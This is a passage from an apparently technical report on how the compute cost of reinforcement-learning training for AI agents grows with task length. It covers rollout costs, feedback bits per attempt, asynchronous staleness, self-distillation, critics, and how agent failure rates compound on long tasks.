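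Developers limit the length of training attempts partly to save computation. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) stopped training attempts at 65,536 tokens and 60 turns but allowed 131,072 tokens and 150 turns in the final tests, because training needs many attempts per task and a test needs only one. Much longer training attempts are technically possible. DeepSeek-V4's developers adapted their reinforcement learning system to million-token contexts. *LongStraw* (2026) ran a training update with two million tokens of context on 32 GPUs, but it kept the model's base weights frozen, so the run was more a test of memory management than an example of ordinary training.

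Published estimates of the dollar cost of one long attempt differ by a factor of up to about 75. In August 2025, Mechanize estimated that attempts at the most advanced training tasks averaged 100,000 tokens and expected the average to reach 500,000 within a year. Its estimate of $480 per task works out to $7.50 per 500,000-token attempt. An essay on Redwood Research's blog from around the same time gives $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt, and $10 to $1,000 for all the attempts at a hard software task.

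Mechanize's price per token is what customers paid for Grok 4's output. Mechanize argues that this is the right measure because a developer could have sold the same computing time to customers. But the price includes a profit margin, and it applies to tokens the model writes, while most of the tokens an agent processes are ones it reads. One reader of the Redwood essay thought its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low because a training run needs about 10,000 attempts. That number looks like the total for a whole run, which would cover many tasks, so it doesn't contradict an estimate for a single task.

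The FLOP count gives a rough check. This calculation assumes that a GPU performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a tenth of the peak speed of an Nvidia H200, and rents for $3 an hour. Excluding the attention term, the example model's million-token attempt takes 2.2 GPU-hours and costs about $7, or about $430 for a group of 64. This is closer to Mechanize's estimate, but a model with 20 billion active parameters would cost a fifth as much, and a less efficient system could cost several times more.

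The number of tokens a task needs can also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model from April 2025 wrote about 43 million tokens to reach that score, and the one from December wrote about 5 million. If agents improve in the same way, they will need shorter attempts, at least for tasks that models can already do. Tasks at the edge of a model's ability may still need attempts as long as before.

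### Time spent waiting

Tests, web searches and simulations can take up much of an attempt's time without using any model FLOP. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues measured how much a better environment can save for a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions, often with more than 100 searches per attempt. Such agents normally train on the live web through a commercial search service. The researchers instead collected web pages in advance, including pages they expected the agent to look for, and ran the searches on their own machines.

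The simulation cut the average time an attempt spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds to 0.8, and cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. It also removed the search service's limit on requests. A training run can involve about 10 million searches. At 300 a second, the limit Ai2 assumed in its comparison, they would take more than nine hours no matter how many GPUs the developer had.

An attempt that fills the 128,000-token context takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the 8N rule, regardless of where the pages come from, so the simulation didn't reduce the model's own computation. Ai2 used the savings to train on longer attempts, so its better environment probably increased the compute per attempt. Ai2 was also surprised to find that training with a weaker search engine made the agent search more persistently and do better on the live web afterwards.

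A better environment can still produce more learning from the same compute. The agent trained in simulation scored 38.2% on the live web, compared with 35.4% for one trained on the live web and 27.5% before training. With the same questions, the researchers' collection of pages also gave better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. These results support the claim that better environments don't reduce the FLOP per attempt, but weaken the claim that they leave the compute needed to train an agent unchanged.

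### Idle hardware

The wait grows when attempts differ in length. The simplest kind of training updates the model only after every attempt in the batch has finished, and *WAR* cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median. Adding GPUs doesn't solve this. *DORA* (2026) explains that a model's writing speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware can move data from memory, so extra arithmetic capacity doesn't shorten the slowest attempts. At 100 tokens a second, writing a million tokens takes 2.8 hours.

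Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained coding agents in four different set-ups and found that the GPUs reserved for updates were idle 30% to 74% of the time. In one run, a single slow attempt took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. In another, they started more attempts than they needed and stopped the unfinished ones as soon as they had a full batch, throwing away 60% of all attempts.

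Discarded attempts count toward a compute cap, but idle GPU time doesn't, because a cap limits FLOP and an idle GPU performs none. Idle time still costs the developer money and delays training. If discarded attempts were as long as the ones kept, generating 2.5 attempts for each one used would raise the compute per useful token from 8N to 11N FLOP. Stopping the slowest attempts also removes many of the longest ones, which *DORA* describes as rich in learning signal, so this shortcut works particularly badly for long tasks.

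A regulator would also have to be careful about inferring FLOP from GPU hours. In the run with the 60% discard rate, the update GPUs reached only 10.5% of their theoretical peak speed, so multiplying their hours by that peak would have overstated the useful computation almost tenfold.

### Learning from an older version of the model

Asynchronous training reduces the idle time by generating attempts and updating the model at the same time. In one common version, PipelineRL, some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others update the model. After each update, the generating GPUs immediately receive the new weights and use them to continue the attempts already under way. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached about the same final performance as a more conventional method, but faster, and that it worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead.

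The drawback is that part of each attempt comes from an older model, a problem known as staleness. If the current version of the date-library agent is half as likely as an older version to begin by rewriting the whole parser, the trainer can correct for the difference by giving that action half the weight. As the versions become more different, these corrections become extreme, and the trainer has to limit them or discard the attempt. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that with too little staleness, GPUs sit idle waiting for the slowest attempts, and with too much, training becomes unstable.

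Asynchronous training can therefore save hours but use some extra FLOP, since the model may learn less from a stale attempt than from a fresh one. A company racing a competitor would usually accept the extra computation. If a company has plenty of GPUs but a strict compute cap, it might do better to let some of them sit idle.

Longer attempts don't always mean more staleness. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derived a formula for the average number of updates that happen between the start of an attempt and its use in training. When generation is slower than training, it is:

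**staleness ≈ (attempts in progress ÷ attempts per update) × tail ratio + ρ**

The tail ratio is the average length of the longest attempt in a group divided by the average length of all attempts, and ρ is the speed of generation divided by the speed of training. Average length cancels out of the staleness calculation because longer attempts also lengthen the gaps between updates. If the number of attempts in progress equals the number per update and ρ is 0.8, a tail ratio of 1.5 gives a staleness of 2.3 updates. A tail ratio of 8 gives 8.8 updates, which is above the limit that worked best for Khatri and colleagues.

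The formula's predictions were within 0.3 updates of the measured values in six runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A day of agent work is very different and could have a much longer tail, but the same reasoning can be applied to very long attempts. If every attempt took a week, staleness could stay low, but the model would get only about one update a week, so 20 updates would take nearly five months. If the developer mixed week-long attempts with short ones and updated the model every ten minutes, the long attempts would come back about 1,000 updates late. Taylor and Taylor, whose company normally accepts a lag of up to eight updates, expect that attempts lasting weeks would force training to stop and wait again.

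Pausing a long attempt and finishing it later doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen, Cheang and Patel tried this and had to keep each sandbox alive between batches, along with its half-edited files. The newer model then had to continue from a state it might never have reached itself, which they suspected contributed to the run's low success rate.

Long attempts also slow down research on training methods. If an attempt takes weeks, researchers need at least that long to find out whether a new algorithm works. They can run several experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one before they can design the next, so even a developer with unlimited compute would face this delay. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who thinks this may be the strongest argument for expecting advanced AI to take a long time.

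## How much feedback one attempt gives

A million-token attempt by the example model, which has 100 billion active parameters, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A pass-or-fail reward shows only whether the attempt succeeded. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord measured this feedback in bits and compared it with what pretraining provides for the same amount of computation. For long agent tasks, pretraining provides about a million times as much.

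### Bits per token

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a single token can provide in pretraining. After a model has learned how common each token is, a token provides about 11 bits. Later in training, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each one then provides about 3 bits.

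In RL the model writes the text itself, so Ord counts only the score as new information. He assumed that early reasoning models trained on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he started from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3. In those tests, o3 could use 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. He guessed that about 1 million of those tokens were output, so training on such tasks would provide less than one bit per million tokens. A million tokens of pretraining text would provide about 3 million bits. The gap is slightly wider in FLOP, because RL has to generate the tokens as well as learn from them. For the example model, one bit takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in pretraining and at least 8 × 10¹⁷ in RL.

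Ord checked the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he took to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. If each parameter stores about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. That storage estimate is probably too high. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays frozen, stored about 2 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, and whole networks may differ, but at that rate GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, which would still put pretraining ahead by a factor of 200,000.

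### Why a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit

The information in an outcome depends on how surprising it is. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If a model passes a task 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.01 bits. The average over both outcomes is the entropy of the pass rate:

**H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))**

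The last column of the table applies this to million-token attempts on the example model.

| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 88 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

A model therefore learns almost nothing from a task far beyond its ability, however much compute the attempt takes. Ord points out that the same is true of tasks it nearly always passes. This matters because many practical uses need reliability above 99%, and because a developer who saves compute by training on short, familiar tasks will also get less information from each attempt.

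Training can't always use even this much feedback, because a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. But the pass rate changes during training. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that RL substantially improved a model's performance on long planning tasks that it had almost never solved before RL, even with repeated attempts. A few early successes make later successes more likely, which makes each later attempt more informative. However, when the data contained twice as much suboptimal as optimal behaviour, outcome rewards helped on short tasks but did little on long ones.

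### Partial scores

A grader that rewards partial success can give more than one bit. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits in theory, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Suppose the date library has 20 tests and the score is the number that pass. There are 21 possible scores, so the score carries at most 4.4 bits, and it carries that much only if all 21 are equally likely.

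Grading each attempt more finely also can't make up for greater length. If attempts become a hundred times longer, a single score would need to carry 100 bits to match the feedback per token that pass-or-fail scoring gave before. The grader would have to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, levels of quality. Scoring each part of the task separately would let the number of scores grow with the task's length, but it requires a way to judge the parts.

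### What a bit is worth

Ord explicitly calls his figures upper limits. A model may learn less than that, and some information is more valuable than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed how few bits a large improvement can need. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems but let training change only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. RL raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. The RL run made about 90,000 attempts, so it used at most 90,000 bits of feedback to set those 208 bits.

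Some of that gain may be superficial, because the same model scores 88% before training in a baseline Morris and colleagues took from other work. Their results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%, and training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%.

Thinking Machines, which runs a model-training service, reports a similar result for larger adapters in *LoRA Without Regret*. It trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits of feedback. An adapter with 3 million parameters did as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire RL run provided at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide that much from about 1.8 million tokens, or about a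 dozen novels.

A small amount of information is enough to choose between things a model can already do, so these experiments don't show that RL can teach a model something new with a few hundred bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a simple example in which picking the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits, yet the best run may score far higher than the others.

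*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates when it provides so little information. It argues that every bit from RL is about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining are about predicting words that have little to do with it. The essay accepts the rest of Ord's argument. RL works when the behaviour a developer wants is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and it can't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on text that resembles agents' work until it succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

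This helps explain why RL works at all, but it doesn't remove the problem with length. If a bit about success is as useful as ten thousand bits about wording, RL makes better use of compute on short and long tasks alike, and a bit from a million-token attempt still takes a hundred times as much compute as one from a 10,000-token attempt. Bits from longer tasks might be more useful, since a pass confirms a longer series of decisions, though a failure could come from any of them.

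Ord thinks RL has succeeded by teaching depth without breadth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a system that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had individually chosen. Ord expects RL to produce strong skills in the areas companies train on and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The 2026 essay also predicts uneven skills, but attributes them to the narrow choice of tasks. If that is the main cause, developers could broaden a model's skills by training on more kinds of task, even if each attempt gives one bit of feedback.

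### Does more RL compute pay off?

Ord also argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, based on results instead of information theory, that scores rise more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL compute is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart fits this fairly well, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

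RL was still worthwhile at first because companies used so little of it that scaling it up barely increased total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading companies were close to this point. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which he considered infeasible.

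Ord linked this poor scaling to the shortage of bits, but the shortage can explain it only if it gets worse as training goes on. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply.

Attempts that grow longer during training would have this effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts lengthened roughly in step with training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of updates, they rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute as they would at a fixed length. This may account for part of Ord's result. A developer could avoid the problem by holding attempts at a fixed length,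 but then the model would get no practice at longer work.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data were too limited for strong conclusions. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points in one company's charts, and outsiders don't know many details of the training behind those charts. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 also depends on a guess about how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

Epoch AI also objects that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the standard method of comparing attempts within a group. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement might not hold at larger scales. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably made RL more efficient since o3, which counts against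 the premise that better environments change nothing. It agrees with Ord that RL improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs.

### Getting more from each attempt

Ord's one-bit limit applies to the score, but an attempt usually produces other evidence, such as error messages, failed tests and replies from users. Researchers have tried several ways to turn this evidence, or a stronger model's judgement, into feedback on individual tokens.

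The largest reported savings come from using a second model as a teacher. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model makes an attempt, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. If the agent repairing the date parser treats 1900 as a leap year, a good teacher will penalise the faulty rule but not the correct lines. The student reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than RL needed, and with 50 to 100 times less compute.

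That teacher had itself learned through RL. Distillation copied the skill with little compute, but someone had already spent the compute to discover it. Thinking Machines compares this to science, where finding a result takes far more work than explaining it. A company training the first agent that can do week-long projects would have no such teacher.

Feedback on each token also makes unfinished attempts useful. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes training on only the first part of each attempt and lengthening that part as training continues. This reduces the amount of text generated and avoids late passages where the teacher's feedback is less reliable.

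A model can also act as its own teacher if it gets extra information after the attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) showed a model the error message from its failed program and had it reassess every token it had written. Training then moved the model towards these reassessments. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

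This method can learn before the first success, when every attempt gets the same pass-or-fail score. Hübotter and colleagues tried it on nine problems that the model solved less than once in 2,000 attempts. With up to 2,750 attempts, the method found a solution 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without training. So a model can learn from a very hard task if the error messages are informative. Nine problems is a small sample, though, and the method did worse than GRPO on one of the smaller models, probably because weak models are poor at recognising their own mistakes.

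Those were single programs, with no series of actions. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that handle customer-service requests and shop online, usually in about ten turns. After each attempt, the model reads the full record of it, writes a short critique of each turn, and uses the critiques to reassess its actions. This method reached 34.9% on retail customer service with one attempt per task, while GRPO reached 33.2% with eight attempts per task.

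Training took 4.9 GPU-hours instead of 9.6. Compute fell by much less than the number of attempts, because writing critiques and reassessing every turn also takes computation. Giving the teacher more information could also make the agent worse. When Liu and colleagues gave the teacher a complete successful demonstration, training lowered the agent's success rate from 27.2% to 22.5%, apparently because the teacher rewarded the agent for copying demonstrated actions that didn't suit its situation.

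A fixed saving, like a fixed inefficiency, doesn't change how training compute grows with the length of an attempt. If critiques halve the compute needed at every length, a developer can train on attempts twice as long with the same compute, but longer attempts still need more. To cancel this increase, the feedback from an attempt would have to grow with its length. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes another form of self-teaching, argues that feedback on every token grows this way. But this too is an upper limit on what an attempt teaches, and many of the bits may be about wording, as they are in pretraining.

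In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict how the environment will respond to each action and to reassess the action after seeing the response. Without any reward for success, the agent beat GRPO by 4.1 percentage points on customer service and 3.6 on tasks that involve writing code to operate apps. Longer attempts provide more of this feedback because they contain more responses to predict, but learning to predict responses isn't the same as learning which actions lead to success.

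Results like these need independent tests. In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO in 132 training runs, covering four kinds of task and three sizes of model. Only two methods, scoring 54.3 and 51.3, beat GRPO's average of 49.7, and none beat it in every setting. On household tasks, one method raised the smallest model's success rate to 74%, compared with 28% for GRPO, but another cut a larger model's rate from 34% before training to 1.5%. The comparison didn't include the three methods whose results are given above, so it doesn't contradict those results. However, Zhong and colleagues found that only three of the ten original papers had measured the cost of training.

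This kind of feedback is also harder to use on long attempts. In *Distill Until Divergence*, Huang and Zhu (2026) argue that once an agent makes a serious mistake, advice drawn from hindsight may no longer fit the agent's situation, so they use detailed feedback only up to the mistake and the final score after it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that judging each token separately can fail to give early decisions credit for what happens later. This matters because the original error usually came early in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated.

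## How many attempts are needed as tasks get longer

The compute needed to train for long tasks also depends on how many attempts the model needs. The argument that long tasks will keep requiring a lot of compute assumes only that this number doesn't fall as tasks get longer, but it may well rise. When an attempt contains more actions, it is harder to tell from a single score which of them mattered, so each update to the model is noisier. The model also has more chances to make a mistake in a longer task, so successes can become too rare to learn from.

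### Noise from actions that made no difference

After each batch of attempts, the training software estimates how to change the model's weights to increase reward. With only a few attempts, this estimate depends partly on chance. If the agent repairing the date library opens an irrelevant file in an attempt that happens to succeed, the update makes opening that file more likely. When an attempt that includes the same action fails, the update makes it less likely, so over many attempts these errors cancel out. An attempt with 200 irrelevant actions adds about 40 times as much variance to the estimate as an attempt with five, because the variances of independent errors add up. If the useful signal stays the same size, an equally accurate estimate requires about 40 times as many attempts.

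Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect with a very simple task. At each step, a small neural network sees a random handwritten digit and labels it, earning 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. No label affects anything that happens later, so the sensible approach is to credit each reward only to the label that earned it. The researchers instead made the algorithm credit earlier labels too, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γ at each step back:

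**γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)**

The horizon h ranged from 1 to 256 in the experiments. At h = 1, γ is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, a label gets 46% of the credit for a reward 100 digits later. The digits don't change, so a longer horizon makes credit assignment harder without making the task harder.

They showed mathematically that the variance of the estimated direction is approximately:

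**variance ≈ V₀ + V₁ × (h + 1/h − 2)**

V₀ is the noise the task has at any horizon, and V₁ reflects the noise from misplaced credit. The 1/h term soon becomes negligible, leaving a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. Averaging over more samples compensates for higher variance, so the number of digits the network needs should follow the same pattern.

The experiment largely confirmed this. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on up to 33.5 million digits and recorded how many digits each needed to reach 99% accuracy. That number rose roughly linearly with the horizon, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers suspected was due to poorly tuned settings.

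The constant can make a large difference. Say a task needs 1 million samples plus 10,000 for each unit of horizon. Going from a horizon of 1 to 100 only about doubles the total, but going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 50. Cotra's formula leaves out the constant, so it would predict a hundredfold increase both times. Hilton and colleagues doubted that the constant is ever negligible in realistic tasks. For a coding agent, it might include all the samples the agent needs to learn about code before the length of a task matters.

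In the same study, the best network size for a given amount of compute grew as a power of compute. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of that power law, not the exponent, so it multiplied the compute needed by about the same factor for small and large models. The exponent seemed to fall slightly at long horizons, but the larger networks hadn't trained for long enough for it to be measured properly.

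The coefficient varied much more between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2 as on digit labelling with a horizon of 1. The exponents were similar, and Hilton and colleagues think horizon length could explain much of the gap. But Dota 2 also has an opponent, a changing situation and strategies to discover, so the 2,000-fold gap doesn't measure the effect of horizon alone.

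The digit task leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. Each step is independent of the others, and the network never has to explore, because trying any label immediately shows whether it was right. The authors also suspect that in real tasks the relevant horizon grows during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

### One score for the whole attempt

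In the digit experiment, every label earns its own reward, however long the horizon. An agent that trains on outcome rewards gets one score for everything it did. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from Scale AI, measured the noise under this harsher condition. They used two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, with attempts of 5, 25 or 200 actions, and gave the reward only after the last action. They approximate the accuracy of an update, meaning how closely it points in the true direction, as:

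**accuracy ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)**

With GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, making attempts 40 times as long (from 5 actions to 200) raised the noise scale 41-fold on the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold on the runner (from 144 to 4,032).

By this formula, getting within 10% of the best possible accuracy on the runner takes about 610 attempts per update when each attempt has 5 actions, and about 17,200 when each has 200. The longer attempts also have 40 times as many actions, so the total number of actions per update rises by a factor of about 1,100. If the same pattern held for language-model agents, a task ten times as long could take nearly a hundred times as much compute, compared with ten times as much under Cotra's formula.

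That would be a large extrapolation from very small networks. Wei and colleagues could measure accuracy only in the control tasks, where they could run about two million attempts to find the true direction. Their theory gives an upper limit on the noise, which grows in proportion to length if the true signal doesn't shrink. Training can also make progress with less accurate updates. Still, the results give no reason to expect longer tasks to need fewer attempts, at least when the only reward comes at the end.

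### What a critic saves

A critic reduces this noise by predicting the final reward partway through an attempt. Suppose its estimate of the date-library agent's chance of success rises from 30% to 60% when the agent opens the file with the faulty rule. Training can then give that action credit for the rise, rather than spreading the final score over the whole attempt. But the critic's mistakes also enter the training signal, and running more attempts doesn't remove them.

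Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that uses a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with few attempts per update. GRPO caught up as the number of attempts increased, because averaging over more attempts removes noise without a critic.

GRPO needed more attempts per update to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. On the pendulum, it took at least 4 attempts per update to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic when each attempt had 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200. On the runner with 200 actions, versions of PPO that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) likewise found that in classic control problems, methods without a critic could compete only on short tasks.

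The language-model results followed a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks that allowed up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO's critic raised scores by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 attempts per update, but made no clear difference at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and took 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute because it has no critic to train and run.

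A critic can therefore cut the compute for long tasks by a factor of nearly four, at least when the developer can run only a few attempts. The saving might be smaller in practice because this critic could see the grading tests and the intended result, which the agent couldn't. The researchers also did only one training run for each command-line setting. They didn't test longer and shorter versions of the same language-model task, so they couldn't say whether the saving grows quickly enough to offset the extra noise.

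### Could a better algorithm avoid the growth?

The noise measurements apply to policy gradient methods, and a different kind of algorithm might need fewer attempts. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal posed this as an open problem in learning theory. To make short and long tasks comparable, they limited the total reward for an attempt to between 0 and 1, whatever its length. Under this limit, the number of attempts proven to be sufficient grew at least in proportion to the number of steps, H, for every known algorithm. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that this growth was necessary, but nobody had proved it.

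Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong with an algorithm whose number of attempts grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. The algorithm needs fewer attempts because it reuses records of earlier ones. In a maze with ten rooms and four doors in each, for example, it records where a door led every time the agent goes through one. To evaluate a new route, it can often replay these records instead of sending the agent through the maze again. Longer attempts produce more records, which help the algorithm evaluate longer routes.

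For this maze, with a tolerance of 0.1 in the final reward, lengthening the task from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the number of attempts guaranteed to be enough by about six. Each attempt still has to run for its full length, so the total number of steps rises by a factor of about 600. Even under this optimistic result, compute grows at least in proportion to length.

The proof also covers only problems small enough to list every possible situation. The guaranteed number of attempts grows with the fifth power of the number of situations and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a language-model agent, the situation includes everything it has read so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. A coding agent would almost never be in the same situation twice, so it would have few records to reuse. Wang, Du and colleagues showed that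 length alone doesn't make the number of attempts grow much, but they didn't provide a method developers could use to train such an agent.

### When successes become rare

All of this assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (its per-step reliability), and any mistake ruins the attempt. Its chance of completing n steps is then 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 tokens per step and the example model with 100 billion active parameters, and excludes the compute used for attention.

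| Steps | Chance of success | Attempts per success | FLOP per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 150 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 2 × 10²² |

Lengthening a task from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the compute needed per success by about 85,000, because each attempt takes 10 times as much compute and a success takes about 8,500 times as many attempts. One success at 1,000 steps would take about 6% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

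Developers would drop such a task long before spending that much. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted pass rates of at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 99% reliability per step, a task falls below those rates at about 410 and 480 steps, respectively. At 1,000 steps, 99.7% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success.

But the growth is exponential only if per-step reliability stays the same as tasks get longer. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and a success takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is ten times the compute needed for 100 steps at 99%, for a task ten times as long. A developer who first raises reliability on shorter tasks could avoid most of the exponential growth in compute.

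Recovering from mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps ruin the attempt. An agent that runs the date library's tests after each change has a good chance of catching and fixing its mistakes, but it has little chance of repairing a mistake like sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

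### Do failures compound in practice?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a simple model of compounding failure fits METR's data fairly well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing (the hazard rate) in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

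The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the data, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He presented the constant rate as a rough approximation.

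Jacob Hilton, the first author of the digit-labelling study, objected that agents can recover from small errors. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he proposed that a long task is about as hard as its hardest subtask, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. This gives a success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + t/T), where t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. As tasks get longer, this rate falls much more slowly than Ord's 2^(−t/T).

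Hilton's model predicts a slope of 1 when METR's success curves are plotted against the logarithm of task length. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Hilton acknowledged that his model has the opposite flaw to Ord's, since agents can also fail on easier subtasks. Ord replied that he expected a better model to replace his own eventually.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate and accepted another researcher's finding that a declining rate fits METR's data better for every AI model. The new curve is approximately 2^(−(t/T)^k), with k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A k of 1 would give a constant rate. The table shows the average number of attempts per success that each curve implies.

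| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% time horizon | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| 24 | 17 million | 106 | 25 |

The curves are similar near the 50% horizon, where METR has the most informative data, but diverge for much longer tasks. Depending on the curve, an agent with a one-hour time horizon has either almost no chance of completing a 24-hour task or a success rate well within the range developers look for. The declining-hazard and hardest-subtask curves fit the data about equally well, and under both, the number of attempts needed grows much more slowly than under the constant-hazard model.

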